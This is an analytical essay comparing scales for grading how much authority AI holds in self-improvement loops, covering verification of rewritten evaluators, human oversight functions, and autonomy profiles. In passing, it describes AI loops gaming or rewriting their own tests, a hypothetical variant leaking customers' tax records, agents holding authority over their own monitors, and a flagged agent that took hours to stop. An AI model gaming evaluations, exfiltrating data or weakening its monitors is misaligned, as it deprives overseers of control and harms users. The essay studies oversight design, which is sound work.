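Two kinds of decision, allocation and verification, don't fit on the ladder. Allocation is the choice of who or what decides at each point, for example that the agent tunes and people approve the code changes. Verification covers whether a proposed revision is valid, when it goes into use, what to monitor afterwards and how to undo it. An example is a rule that every new removal program must first pass a test on recorded traffic.

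Tan keeps verification separate because a new program is only a candidate until something else accepts it. Two websites could both have self-rewriting caches, but one might install every new program immediately while the other tests each one for a week first.

Tan reserves the term "AI-native" for systems that meet four conditions. The AI must have strong self-rewriting authority and control allocation from the implementation level down. Every revision must pass verification, with a tested non-AI version kept as a fallback. People must own the purpose, the objective and the invariants. A cache that runs on plain code could qualify if an AI keeps rewriting that code under these conditions.

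A powerful model is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a system AI-native. In a shorter version for SIGOPS, a professional group for operating-systems researchers, Tan gives the example of an AI that discovers a superhuman algorithm in a single run. The AI has no continuing authority over any system that uses the algorithm, so the discovery doesn't make that system AI-native.

### What a certificate proves

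Tan requires evidence for each grade, in the form of a certificate that people can audit:

- For self-tuning, it is a log of what changed in the workload, how the AI changed the settings and what happened.
- For self-rewriting, it is the code change, the record of its passing verification, the evidence that triggered it, and the retained fallback. An ordinary code review can check all of these.
- For self-architecting, it is the new design and the new verification procedure, with an argument that this procedure still protects the invariants.

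The certificates in Tan's scheme have an advantage over levels that manufacturers assign by declaring their intentions, but they establish only the minimum authority an AI has. A code change proves that the AI could rewrite the removal program, but it doesn't rule out that the AI could also change the tests. The autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues proposed set a maximum, which is usually what a regulator would want to know. To establish a maximum under Tan's scheme, an auditor would also have to examine the AI's permissions.

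What a system permits can also differ from what it has done. Tan defines the grades by permission, but the certificates record actual revisions. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI for running computer services, also treats autonomy as authority and separates it from capability. It grades each system by the authority the system exercised during evaluation, even if the design would allow more. By that standard, an AI that is allowed to rewrite code but has never done so gets a lower grade than its permissions suggest.

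### From caches to AI that improves AI

Tan classifies learned models that run inside ordinary software, placing a model's weights at the policy level and each decision it makes at the runtime level, but does not apply the scheme to AI systems that improve AI. The table below extends the scheme to them.

| Part of an AI system | Closest place in the scheme | Example of a revision |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Purpose | Making a model for tutoring children instead of writing code |
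| Objective | Design | Judging the tutor by its worst answers, not its average |
| Harness code, model architecture | Implementation | Adding a tool that checks arithmetic |
| Weights, prompts, settings | Policy | Training the model on more lessons |
| A single answer or tool call | Runtime | None |
| Tests that variants must pass | Verification | Raising the pass mark |
| Training method | No single place | Replacing imitation with trial and error |

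Evaluation consists of deciding what makes a tutor good, which is a design decision, and using a test to accept or reject a new version, which is verification. An AI could have authority over either without the other.

The training method is hard to place because it is the decider that picks the weights. Engineers can treat the software that tunes a cache as outside the product, but in an improvement loop, the training software may be what the AI is trying to improve. It makes more sense to give the training method its own levels, with the training code as its implementation, the learning rate as a policy setting, and each adjustment of the weights as a runtime decision.

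*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes a system that fits this second set of levels. Its agents edited training code, launched runs and used the results to plan further changes, without human intervention during the search. They improved all three training recipes they started with. An external evaluator measured the results, so the agents had authority to rewrite the training code but not the evaluation.

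The distinction between weak and strong forms is also less informative here. A cache needs revising when its traffic changes, so detecting the change is valuable. The Darwin Gödel Machine tries to improve in every round, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Its rounds follow a schedule, so it is weakly self-rewriting, but adding a detector would matter much less than it would for the cache.

### Parameters, code and weights

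Tan acknowledges that the line between policy and implementation is a convention. For example, a threshold is a parameter if it is stored in a settings file but code if it is written into the program. Designers can deliberately move decisions across the line so that those needing frequent revision are easy to change.

AI systems make the line even less stable. A coding agent may have a "skill", a set of written instructions that it reads each time it does a recurring job. *Skill-to-LoRA* (2026) describes a method that trains a small set of additional weights from the skill and demonstrations of it. The agent then loads these weights instead of the full instructions. If the skill had been part of the harness code, this conversion would have moved it from implementation to policy without changing its function.

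A more serious problem is that the order of the levels no longer matches the stakes. An AI that may retrain its own weights but not edit its harness is only self-tuning, the lowest grade. One that may add a tool for viewing selected lines of a file gets a higher grade, self-rewriting, even though retraining can alter almost everything a model does. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that weight updates could in principle change an agent's values and objectives. It advises prohibiting such updates in current production systems, while allowing agents to write new skills under human review.

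The certificates have the same problem. A log is adequate for a cache setting because an engineer can understand what it means for a threshold to go from 10 to 20. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a model's knowledge is spread over billions of parameters, which makes it hard to audit why the model behaved as it did. A log of new weights and test scores would therefore reveal less than a code change, even though the weight update belongs to the lower grade.

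Tan expects policy to change more often than implementation, but developers may rewrite an agent's skills more often than they retrain its model, according to *Evolving Together, Failing Apart* (2026). The paper found that a model trained together with its skills becomes sensitive to later changes in them. Tan's rules require a new choice of settings for each new program. A company that edits the harness but keeps the old weights has chosen those weights for the new harness, perhaps without testing whether the two still work together.

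For AI systems, then, the grades are more useful for naming what an AI may change than for ranking how much authority it has.

### Who checks a new checker

Current research systems mostly avoid Tan's problem of who checks a rewritten checker by restricting what the AI can edit. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the AI edit its own improvement procedure but fixed the evaluator, the task data, the underlying model and the number of rounds, partly to prevent the AI from gaming the evaluation. Their main experiments also fixed the rule for selecting parents.

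The AI in such a system can have broad revision authority even when verification is loose. According to *Beneath the Surface* (2026), the initial version of Hyperagents adds any variant that completes its evaluation to its archive, even if it scores no better than its parent. This is tolerable for an archive in a sandbox but would be reckless for a product.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) went further and let the evaluators evolve. In its coding experiments, an AI reviewer grades the code that other agents write. The reviewer stays the same for a stretch of the search, while the system develops possible replacements and tests them on a fixed set of past code changes that people accepted or rejected. A replacement takes over only if it scores better on this set. The system then deletes the grades that depended on the old reviewer, because they are no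 longer comparable. On held-out tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE, the best coder from this search passed 82.1%, against 75.0% for a search with fixed evaluation.

The fixed set limits how much a new reviewer can lose. If every estimate of a reviewer's true score Q on the set is within η of the correct value, then choosing the highest estimate guarantees:

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

With a margin of 2 percentage points, the new reviewer could be at most 4 points worse than the old one. This would happen if its estimate was 2 points too high and the old reviewer's was 2 points too low. The guarantee covers only agreement with those past human decisions, not whether they were right or apply to new kinds of code.

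The AI may therefore revise the reviewer, but people still control the standard used to judge reviewers. *VeriEvolve* (2026) finds that other recent systems that change their evaluators all check the new one against something external, such as a benchmark, a formal proof checker or human judgement. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) requires such a check, and requires that a new evaluator be approved by an authority that the update cannot modify or replace.

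*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no fully automated check, even one that nobody has altered, can accept every real improvement and reject everything else if it must reach a verdict on every possible program. The proof constructs a program that runs the check on itself, then performs badly if the check would accept it and well if the check would reject it.

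Limiting the running time and the number of candidates removes this obstacle, but only for the score within those limits. Moser and colleagues show how a loop can still go wrong without any deception. Suppose an agent can solve all ten of its tasks, but too slowly for the time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes it fast enough on one task but unable to solve another. After five updates, its score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks it can solve given enough time has fallen from ten to five. Every update would have a valid record of passing verification. Moser and colleagues recommend occasional tests with a longer time limit, which would expose the loss.

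Their theorems do not cover checks that consult a person. Human review might therefore help, but the theorems are not evidence that human reviewers would do better.

### Purpose as a rule

Tan's claim that people must continue to set a system's purpose is a norm, not a finding about who sets it in existing systems. AI-Native Systems Research, a separate research group, similarly proposes that people define the objectives, constraints and governance of such systems. This agreement shows that the rule is popular among designers, but an auditor would still have to check whether a particular company follows it.

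The rule is also hard to apply because Tan places some goals at two levels. A service-level agreement, a promise about performance such as a maximum response time, appears as an example of both purpose and design. Tan limits a self-architecting AI only by the human-owned purpose, so the AI has to keep the promise if it is part of the purpose. If the promise is part of the design, the AI could relax it, although the system would then no longer qualify as AI-native.

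People might set an AI tutor's purpose as "help children learn" and let the AI decide how to measure learning. If the AI chose scores on short quizzes, it could make the tutor focus on preparing children for quizzes without changing the stated purpose. Setting such a vague purpose would therefore give people little control over what the tutor becomes.

The coding agent in *Ouroboros* (2026) is another difficult case. Its rules let it rewrite its code, its prompts and its "identity profile", subject to review by several AI models. Human operators can always stop it, restore an earlier version or replace it, but whether they alone control its purpose depends on how much the identity profile determines what the agent tries to do.

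Tan invites readers to say what would falsify the definition. An AI that changed its own purpose wouldn't falsify it, because the system would not count as AI-native. The system would not get a higher grade either, since the ladder ends at design. It could fit the top level of Takahashi's scale for laboratories.

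## Which human functions should define the levels?

Tan and Takahashi disagree about whether a scale should extend to an AI that chooses its own purpose, and the other scales also differ over which human functions matter enough to separate one level from the next. Any of the seven functions could mark a level, but a good candidate should pass three tests:

- Handing the function to AI changes what the loop can produce.
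- An outsider can find out who performs it.
- The answer doesn't already follow from who performs another function.

For example, suppose a company runs a loop to improve an assistant that answers questions about income tax, and lets the AI name the variants. Anyone could check who chose the names, and who performs the other functions doesn't determine who chooses them. But the names don't affect the assistant, so naming variants would be a useless boundary between levels.

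Research on self-improvement tends to concentrate on a few of the functions. *Dalek* (2026), a paper on agent design, describes the field as centered on what changes, who evaluates it and how the loop retains a result. These cover the search space, evaluation and selection, but not who sets the objective, who releases the results or who can stop the loop.

### Setting the objective

The top boundary in the *ZGCM-1* rubric separates L4 agents, which plan and carry out work within objectives that people define, from L5 agents, which also identify research objectives. When designing learning algorithms, an L4 agent tries out ways to reach a given learning objective, while an L5 agent also works out which questions about algorithms need research. Tan notes that in the autonomy levels for telecommunications networks, setting intent is similarly the function that people keep longest.

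A boundary here makes sense because the objective affects all the later work. If the tax assistant's objective changes from giving correct answers to keeping customers subscribed, the loop will select different variants, even if nobody changes the code that proposes them.

Duan and colleagues, however, let people keep the objective at their top level, since an AI can redesign its whole improvement process to pursue a goal that a person set. Tan leaves the purpose with people at every level, so who sets the purpose cannot distinguish the levels of that scale. A boundary based on who sets the objective also separates few existing systems. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, conclude from public sources that people at the leading companies still set the higher-level directions. If so, this boundary would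 put a simple search over training settings on the same side as most of a leading company's research.

A scale can still mark the point where AI takes over a human function, even if its designers advise against going that far. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* reserves Level 5 for systems that form their own hypotheses, but recommends Levels 3 and 4 for national facilities shared by many research groups. Failures at these facilities are expensive, and the paper considers the risk of using Level 5 systems there unacceptable.

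It is harder to tell when an AI has set an objective. Suppose an engineer tells the AI to improve the tax assistant, and the AI finds that the assistant often gets foreign income wrong and decides to work on that. Duan and colleagues would place this at Level 3, where the AI decides what to learn next. On the *ZGCM-1* rubric it could still be L4, because the AI is working towards a goal a person gave it.

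Der Spiegel (2026) reports a stricter view from a researcher named Yang, who thinks a truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would divide that goal into smaller tasks itself. A person would still set the objective, but so briefly that the AI would make nearly all the important choices.

Outsiders can read a company's stated objective but can't be sure the loop follows it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says evaluators should distinguish authorized changes in human goals from unauthorized drift. To do so, they would need a record of who approved each change.

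Pistillo and colleagues suggest an indirect measure based on how much computing power agents may use for experiments at their own discretion, and which training runs and tests they can access. An agent without these resources has little opportunity to pursue a direction that nobody approved. Having ample resources is weaker evidence that an agent chooses its own direction, because it may use them all on a question that a person chose.

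### Defining the search space

Takahashi's scale and the scale by Tom and colleagues both include a level where the AI gains control over part of the search space. An earlier paper, *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part I* (2020), uses the limits on this space as one of its criteria for judging autonomy. According to the paper, people need to intervene less in choosing experiments when the search space is small and the experiments are cheap.

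This observation is a good argument for grading the search space. A loop that picks the best of twenty wordings for the tax assistant's prompt could run for months without people, because they have already removed nearly every choice that might require their help. A scale that counted only human interventions during the run would give this loop a high grade.

But what the space contains matters more than who or what defines it. An engineer might let the loop change all of the assistant's code, while another company's AI might have the authority to define the space but use that authority only to add a twenty-first wording. The second loop has passed the boundary, but it can produce far less than the first.

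Some researchers think closing the loop matters more. Like Tobias and Wahab, *Perspectives for self-driving labs in synthetic biology* (2022) treats Level 3 on Beal and Rogers's scale as the minimum for a self-driving laboratory, because the machine closes the loop at that level.

The search space is fairly easy to inspect in software, since it depends largely on which files and settings the AI may change. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* lists what its robot agent can't change: the division of tasks into separate sets, the rules for accepting changes and promoting new versions, the budget for model requests, and the models themselves. An auditor could compare such a list with the agent's actual permissions.

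The same list shows why the search space is hard to separate from the other functions. The division of tasks is part of the evaluation, the acceptance rules govern selection, and the budget limits how long the loop can run. If the AI could add these three items to its search space, it could take over three more functions.

Duan and colleagues, like Zhou and colleagues, place an important boundary at the point where the search space expands to include the improvement procedure. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* similarly reserves the term "recursive development" for changes to the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit later updates. These boundaries depend on what the search space contains, regardless of who put it there.

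### Proposing variants

A scale should place the point where AI takes over proposing variants from humans near the bottom, because until then the process is mostly ordinary engineering. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which researchers specify the first system, the constraints and the evaluation protocol, and AI proposes and tests the successors.

Code repositories usually record who wrote each change, so outsiders with access can check this function. The records show less about who had the idea. An engineer might tell an AI to give the tax assistant a calculator, or the AI might notice arithmetic mistakes and decide to add one. The repository would list the AI as the code's author in both cases, but on Duan and colleagues' ladder the first is Level 1 and the second is Level 2.

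The main objection to this boundary is that many systems have already passed it. Self-driving laboratories and software that tunes training settings have proposed their own variants for years.

The effect of handing over this function also depends on the model. *Dalek* summarizes an experiment called STOP, in which a program that improves other programs tried to improve its own code. Average performance rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 and fell with weaker models. AI did the same job in each case, so a level that marks the handover would not show whether the program was improving.

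### Setting the evaluation and selecting variants

Suppose people write a test of 500 tax questions, and a program keeps the variant that answers the most correctly. Under SAE's conventions, the selection is automated because software performs it, even though people wrote the test. In Tan's terms, the program occupies the decision and people have the authority to revise it.

A scale could settle such cases by how much judgement the written rules leave to whatever applies them. Here they leave none because the program only counts, so it makes sense to credit the selection to the people who wrote the test and the rule. If they had told a language model to keep the variant with the clearest and most accurate answers, the model would have had to weigh clarity against accuracy, and so would have done some of the selecting.

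Real evaluations often combine fixed rules with judgment. *ZGCM-1* uses a diagnostic benchmark of 2,503 short tests. Ordinary programs score the answers where a fixed rule is enough, and a separate model applies written rubrics to the rest.

Selection involves both writing the test and deciding what to do with the scores. The Darwin Gödel Machine did much worse without its archive of earlier agents, even though the tests were the same. But once people have fixed both the test and the rule for using its scores, a separate boundary for selection adds nothing.

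*AutoResearch AI* (2026) is one of the scales that emphasize human judgement of results. Its levels, L0 to L4, depend on who controls the workflow, who carries out the tasks and who has the authority to validate results. At L2, AI may do much of the research, but the work isn't finished until people have judged the results. This boundary matters because they can reject anything the AI produces.

Approval records don't show whether a person used any judgement. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing reviewers with deliberately flawed proposals, and cite a precedent in US airports, where the security agency projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray images. Reviewers may be more careful when they suspect a test, so the results would probably overstate how many flaws they catch in normal work.

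Controlling the evaluation has a wider effect than controlling one selection, because a new test changes the ranking of every later variant. In the *ZGCM-1* rubric, this control passes from people to the AI in steps. At L3, the AI investigates a model's weaknesses, but people review changes to the evaluation's objectives. At L4, it designs additional tests for objectives that people set, and at L5, it also develops the criteria.

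A boundary here is difficult because a loop that can change its own tests can raise its score without improving. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* therefore requires that people be able to test a system's standards independently of the rule the system is revising.

*ZGCM-1* reaches a similar conclusion from building a benchmark with AI help. It found that models working alone could repeat earlier assumptions or overlook errors they shared, so human experts settled disagreements and approved the important changes. The paper reports this as practical experience and gives no measured comparison with a benchmark that models revised alone.

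A level defined only as "AI sets the evaluation" would also hide cases where the AI controls just part of the evaluation. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, for example, the AI could replace its reviewers but not the standard for judging them.

An outsider can still learn more from an evaluation than from a stated objective. The company may say that it wants correct tax advice, but its test shows whether a correct answer that omits an important exception gets full marks.

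### Deploying results

Dobrin and Chmiel base most of their scale on permission to act:

- At A1, people carry out every action.
- At A2, the system proposes an action, and a person approves and executes it.
- At A3, the system executes the action after a person approves it.
- At A4, it acts without approval and notifies a person.
- At A5, it acts alone within constraints.

For model deployment, the *ZGCM-1* rubric requires human approval of full releases and major rollbacks at L3. At L4, the AI handles staged releases and rollbacks within limits that people have authorized.

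The case for marking deployment is that a bad variant usually does little harm until somebody uses it. Release decisions also tend to leave records. Pistillo and colleagues recommend that companies list the decisions they reserve for people, such as internal deployments and large training runs, and report any that an agent made anyway. Outsiders could then compare a company's rules with what happened.

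A person can have a veto over releases while AI does everything else. Suppose an AI chooses the objective for an AI tax assistant, writes its tests and improves it for a year, and a manager then decides whether to release it to customers. A scale based mainly on the veto would give this process the same grade as one in which engineers directed every step and the same manager made the final decision.

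Deployment also doesn't always affect what a loop can produce. Releasing the assistant to customers affects the loop only if their questions become training data or tests. Internal deployment can matter more, since a new version may help build the next one. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, though, the selection rule already determined which agents helped build the next ones.

ARYA's top level, A6, depends on the system's search space instead of its permissions. The system can change its own architecture, algorithms and parameters if the changes pass formal verification, while people act as auditors. A system that rewrote its own algorithms but waited for a person to approve each change would have no obvious place on the scale, because its permissions would fit A3 but its search space would fit A6.

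### Starting or stopping the loop

Many scales leave out the decision about whether and when to start a task. SAE excludes decisions about whether and when to travel, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's examples are inconsistent about whether this function counts. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework for companies that use AI agents, uses it to define the lowest boundary. Its A1 agents do bounded tasks only when a person explicitly invokes them. From A3 to A5, control moves from supervision during a run to rules set beforehand, and then to delegated authority.

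The trigger, which separates Tan's weak and strong forms, can make a practical difference. A tax assistant whose loop starts by itself could begin adapting on the day a new tax law takes effect, while one whose loop must be started by an engineer might give outdated advice until someone notices.

Starting a loop can also be a formality. A person who presses a button in January and returns in December has started the loop but has had almost no influence on its work. If a company schedules a loop to run every Monday, the log will show that software started each run, even though a person made the decision months earlier.

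Starting a campaign can be more than a formality. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, nothing runs until a researcher approves and enables the campaign, and this approval also sets the limits within which the agent selects measurements. But the researcher's influence comes mainly from setting those limits, which a scale could already record under the search space.

Stopping should probably be a separate entry, because the authority to stop a loop is useful only if someone can exercise it in time. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but ending the run took another two and a half hours. A scale that recorded only who was allowed to stop the run would not show this delay.

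### Two loops with ten human decisions each

A scale could instead count human decisions, which might seem simpler than choosing among the functions. Suppose the company runs two versions of its loop for ten weeks. In both, an AI writes 100 variants of the tax assistant's code each week, and a program scores them and picks the best.

In the approval loop, the test never changes. Every Friday, an engineer approves or rejects the winning variant. If she approves it, the next week's variants build on it. Otherwise, they build on the version the company already had.

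In the rewriting loop, the winner automatically replaces the old version every Friday. On Mondays, before the AI proposes anything, an engineer reads some of the assistant's recent answers and rewrites the test for the coming week.

Each engineer makes ten decisions, and each loop tests 1,000 variants, so the number and proportion of human decisions are the same in both loops. The resulting assistants could still differ, because the engineers don't only slow the loops down; they can also influence the results in different ways.

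Suppose the original test rewards short answers, and the assistant starts to leave out important exceptions. In each of her ten choices, the approving engineer can only accept or reject the variant that the test ranked first. If she rejects it, the same test will still favour short answers the next week. The rewriting engineer can change the test to deduct points for missing exceptions, which affects all 100 variants in every later week.

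Suppose a winning variant gives excellent answers but also sends customers' tax records to an outside website. The approving engineer can keep it out of the product if she notices the problem. The rewriting engineer sees the variant only after it has replaced the old version. He can change the test to penalize leaks, but the assistant may already have leaked some records.

The rewriting loop resembles BOARS, a laboratory workflow that *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) describes. An operator votes measurements up or down as they arrive, which redefines the goal during the experiment. BOARS found the result the operator wanted significantly faster than manual optimization did. That comparison supports changing the goal during a search, but it doesn't show that rewriting an evaluation gives people more control than approving variants.

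The scales grade the two loops as follows:

| Scale | Approval loop | Rewriting loop |
|---|---|---|
| Dobrin and Chmiel | A3 | A4 if the system notifies someone, otherwise A5 |
| Feng and colleagues | Level 4, with the engineer as approver | Closest to Level 3, with the engineer as consultant |
| Tan | Weakly self-rewriting | Weakly self-rewriting |
| Duan and colleagues | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| Zhou and colleagues, without the need for physical evidence | L0 | L0 |

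Dobrin and Chmiel's scale gives the rewriting loop the higher grade because nobody has to approve its variants. Feng's levels put the loop lower because its engineer keeps supplying preferences, which is more involvement than only approving finished work.

Tan grades both loops the same because in each one an AI rewrites the assistant's code on a schedule. The engineers' decisions don't affect the grades because they belong to verification, which Tan keeps separate. Duan and colleagues' ladder also puts both loops at the same level, because in both the AI works out its own fixes while people decide what counts as good advice.

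Both loops are at L0 on the robot ladder, but for different reasons. In the approval loop, a person must approve each change for it to be kept. In the rewriting loop, the engineer edits a test that selects variants. That test is part of the improvement procedure, which Zhou and colleagues don't allow people to change during self-improvement. The engineer could add questions to an independent evaluator without lowering the grade, as long as the loop never used that evaluator for selection.

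### Where the scales agree and disagree

All six scales in the table below allow AI to propose variants before the top level, and all six mark some expansion of what it can change. They differ most clearly on objectives. *ZGCM-1* and Takahashi hand these over to AI at the top level, Duan and colleagues let people keep them, and Tan never hands them over. This is partly because the scales have different purposes. Tan's definition sets out what designers should allow, while the *ZGCM-1* rubric describes how much of the work AI is doing. In the table, "Not marked" means the scale has no boundary for that function.

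| Function | *ZGCM-1* | Duan and colleagues | Tan | Takahashi | Dobrin and Chmiel | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the objective | L5 | People may keep it at the top; AI chooses what to learn at Level 3 | People always keep the purpose | Level 6, for the purpose | Not marked | Not marked |
| Defining the search space | L3 with approval for major changes, L4 without | Level 5, when it includes the improvement process | Each grade widens what AI may revise | Level 4, for the form of hypotheses | A6, when it includes the system's own design | L2 and L4, when it includes the improvement procedure |
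| Proposing variants | L3 | Level 2, for the AI's own fixes | Every grade | Level 1 | A2 | L1 |
| Setting the evaluation | L4 for extra tests, L5 for criteria | People may keep it at the top | Separate from the grades, though a redesign can change the tests | Level 5, when AI decides what information is worth having | Not marked | AI may change the internal check at L2 and L4, but never the independent evaluator |
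| Selecting variants | L4, when routine approval ends | Not marked separately | Separate from the grades | Not marked | A4, when approval ends | L1 |
| Deploying results | L4, within authorized limits | People may keep a veto at the top | Separate from the grades | Not marked | A4, when approval ends | Not marked |
| Starting or stopping the loop | AI launches preset experiments at L2; the whole loop is not marked | People may keep control through resources | Starting separates weak from strong forms; stopping is not marked | Not marked | Not marked | Not marked |

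## Can one number describe a loop?

The scales differ on which functions people should give up and in what order, but nearly all express the result as one number. The alternative, an autonomy profile, grades each function or task separately. The disagreement over which to use is partly about arithmetic.

### Eight rungs and 128 combinations

Suppose each of the seven functions belongs entirely to people or entirely to AI. There are then 2⁷ = 128 ways to divide them. A scale on which AI takes over one function at a time has only eight levels, from none to all seven, so it leaves out the other 120 combinations. Its designer also has to choose one of 7! = 5,040 possible orders for handing over the functions.

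A scale that ranks functions in a fixed order, from proposing variants to setting the objective, works only if AI takes them over in that order in every loop. But a company could let an AI judge and release prompts that its engineers still write. AI would then handle selection and deployment but not proposing, so no level on the scale would describe that loop.

Counting the functions that AI performs avoids the problem of order but reveals little about the loop. A score of three covers 35 different loops. In one, the AI proposes, selects and deploys variants of a product that people have closely defined. In another, it sets the objective, the search space and the evaluation, and engineers build what it specifies.

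The gap widens if rules that people fixed in advance, like the formula that picked parents in the Darwin Gödel Machine, are also counted as possible holders of a function. Seven functions with three possible holders each give 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, but a ladder that moved one function one step at a time, from people to a fixed rule to AI, would have 15 rungs.

A scale for software engineering similarly reduces a smaller set of distinctions to one number. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) starts from four kinds of authority: to carry out an assigned task, to structure the work, to initiate further action and to modify the collaboration itself. If each could be granted or withheld separately, there would be 16 combinations, but the scale has five levels. For example, an agent might open a new task whenever a training run fails but have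 to follow a checklist when it does the task. That agent can initiate work but not structure it, so it doesn't fit neatly into any of the five levels.

### What dependence removes

Defenders of ladders would be partly right to reply that many of the 128 combinations could never occur, because the functions depend on one another.

An AI that may define the search space however it likes could take over evaluation, selection and stopping too. Ruling out every combination in which the AI has this freedom but people supposedly hold any of those three functions removes 56 of the 128, leaving 72. If the company also releases whatever the loop selects, whoever selects also deploys, which leaves 36 combinations, still far more than eight.

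Neither restriction is permanent. The company could move the test code to a server that the AI cannot write to, or require a signature before each release, and some of the missing combinations would become possible again. The possible combinations therefore depend on the permissions in a particular loop, and someone designing a general-purpose ladder can't know those in advance.

A ladder works best when each level includes the one below it. Tan's scheme does this, since an AI that may replace a program may also change its settings, so a single grade loses little information. But allocation and verification don't fit on Tan's ladder, so a complete description needs two more axes, which makes it a small profile rather than one number.

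### Older arguments for separate grades

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens addressed this problem in 2000, when they revised Sheridan's ten-level scale. They divided a system's work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each function gets its own level of automation, from low to high. For example, an air traffic system could collect and combine radar data automatically but leave a controller to decide which aircraft turns.

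Applied to an improvement loop, this model could distinguish a system that only gathers test results from one that acts on them. It is less useful for describing who sets the objective or the search space, because its four functions cover how a system handles a task someone has already defined.

3GPP, the partnership of standards bodies that writes the specifications for mobile networks, has a similar scheme. Its levels grade execution, analysis, decision and intent separately, according to Tan. A network could reroute traffic by itself while engineers still set its intent, such as giving emergency calls priority. The scheme also assumes an order, in which people keep control of intent longest. That assumption is less of a problem for telecom operators than for AI companies, because operators broadly agree on what running a network involves.

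The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense, went further in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) and recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy. The board thought levels drew attention to the computer and away from how people and computers work together. It wanted designers to state which cognitive functions the person and the computer would each perform, and to allow for changes in that division between phases of a mission and between ranks of the command structure.

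The point about phases applies well to loops. Engineers may read every variant in the first week of a loop and none by the sixth, so a single level for the whole run would describe neither week accurately. A profile has the same weakness unless somebody records it more than once.

*AI4AI Survey* (Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of hundreds of studies, warns against combining independent dimensions of self-improving AI into a single autonomy scale, as Zhou and colleagues report. It records what a system improves separately from whether the gains transfer to tasks held back for testing. Chen and colleagues also use two axes, one for what the system improves and one for how closed the loop is.

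Zhou and colleagues cite the warning and follow it only in part. Their scale for robots combines two criteria, but they number the combinations in a single sequence. Anyone who knows the scale can still tell from the number where a robot falls on both criteria, so the numbering misleads only people who read it as a ranking.

### From seven functions to sixty tasks

A profile of seven functions may itself be too coarse for a company with thousands of people and agents. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, divides the work of a frontier AI company into more than 60 tasks. The idea comes from O\*NET, a database that economists use to study automation across about 1,000 American occupations. O\*NET's own entries are too broad for this purpose. For example, one task listed for computer scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions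 "involving computer hardware and software", which could cover nearly everything they do.

Epoch AI sorts its tasks into six categories that follow the research cycle. The category for running systems, for instance, includes watching training runs for problems, keeping computing clusters healthy and keeping the service reliable for users. Each task gets a rating for how far current AI automates it:

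| Rating | AI's part in the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Occasionally convenient, without changing how people do the work |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large chunks under close human direction |
| 4 | Completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises and approves |
| 5 | Does the task end to end with little or no human involvement |

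Epoch AI split a task if it thought AI would plausibly take over the parts at very different times. It made especially fine divisions in work that calls for research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about how well AI can do such work.

Results from OpenAI suggest that such differences are large. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the company's agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). These figures measure capability, and a company could still keep people in charge of the checks. But it would have little reason to hand both jobs to agents at the same time, which the overall average doesn't show.

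Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective, and the rubric's main criterion changes along the scale. Ratings 1 and 2 depend heavily on how useful AI is, while 4 and 5 depend more on how much a person still does. An AI that made a researcher ten times faster might get only a 2 if she still directed every step.

A list of tasks also goes out of date faster than a list of functions. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo to summarise results, which AI systems may not need to do if they have other ways to communicate. Future systems might even make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, and then the task list would leave out what mattered. A person or an AI system would still have to perform functions such as setting an objective and deciding which results to keep.

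The list already has gaps. Pistillo and colleagues note that it covers decisions such as which experiment to run next and what to ship to the main model, but omits safety-critical ones such as whether to relax the monitoring of AI agents. A company could complete all 60 entries honestly without revealing that an agent had authority over its own monitors.

High grades on every task would not show that AI can run the whole loop either. In their review, Wu and colleagues describe a "composition gap", in which systems do well on individual components but rarely combine them into reliable improvement from start to finish. They also report that people still largely set the goals and decide what counts as progress. High ratings on dozens of routine tasks could obscure that fact.

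### Counting the decisions that wait for a person

The share of decisions that Li and colleagues propose reporting alongside their levels for molecular agents is the human-intervention rate:

R_H = N_gate / N_decision

N_decision is the number of consequential decisions in a workflow, and N_gate is the number of those decisions that cannot go ahead until a person acts. If an agent makes 200 such decisions and 10 of them are mandatory human gates, R_H is 10/200, or 0.05.

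The rate doesn't depend on which decisions people make. Ten approvals of small purchases give the same 0.05 as ten approvals of objectives, tests and releases. The two loops with ten human decisions each also had identical rates, even though their engineers had different powers. Tan's scheme suggests that this problem will be common, because the decisions with the highest stakes are also the rarest. The rate weights every decision equally, so it mostly reflects the frequent, trivial ones.

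The rate also depends on what counts as a consequential decision. If the agent's log records every file edit as a decision, the 200 decisions may become 2,000, and R_H would fall to 0.005 with the same ten gates. Counting only important decisions helps, but then the rate depends on who judges importance.

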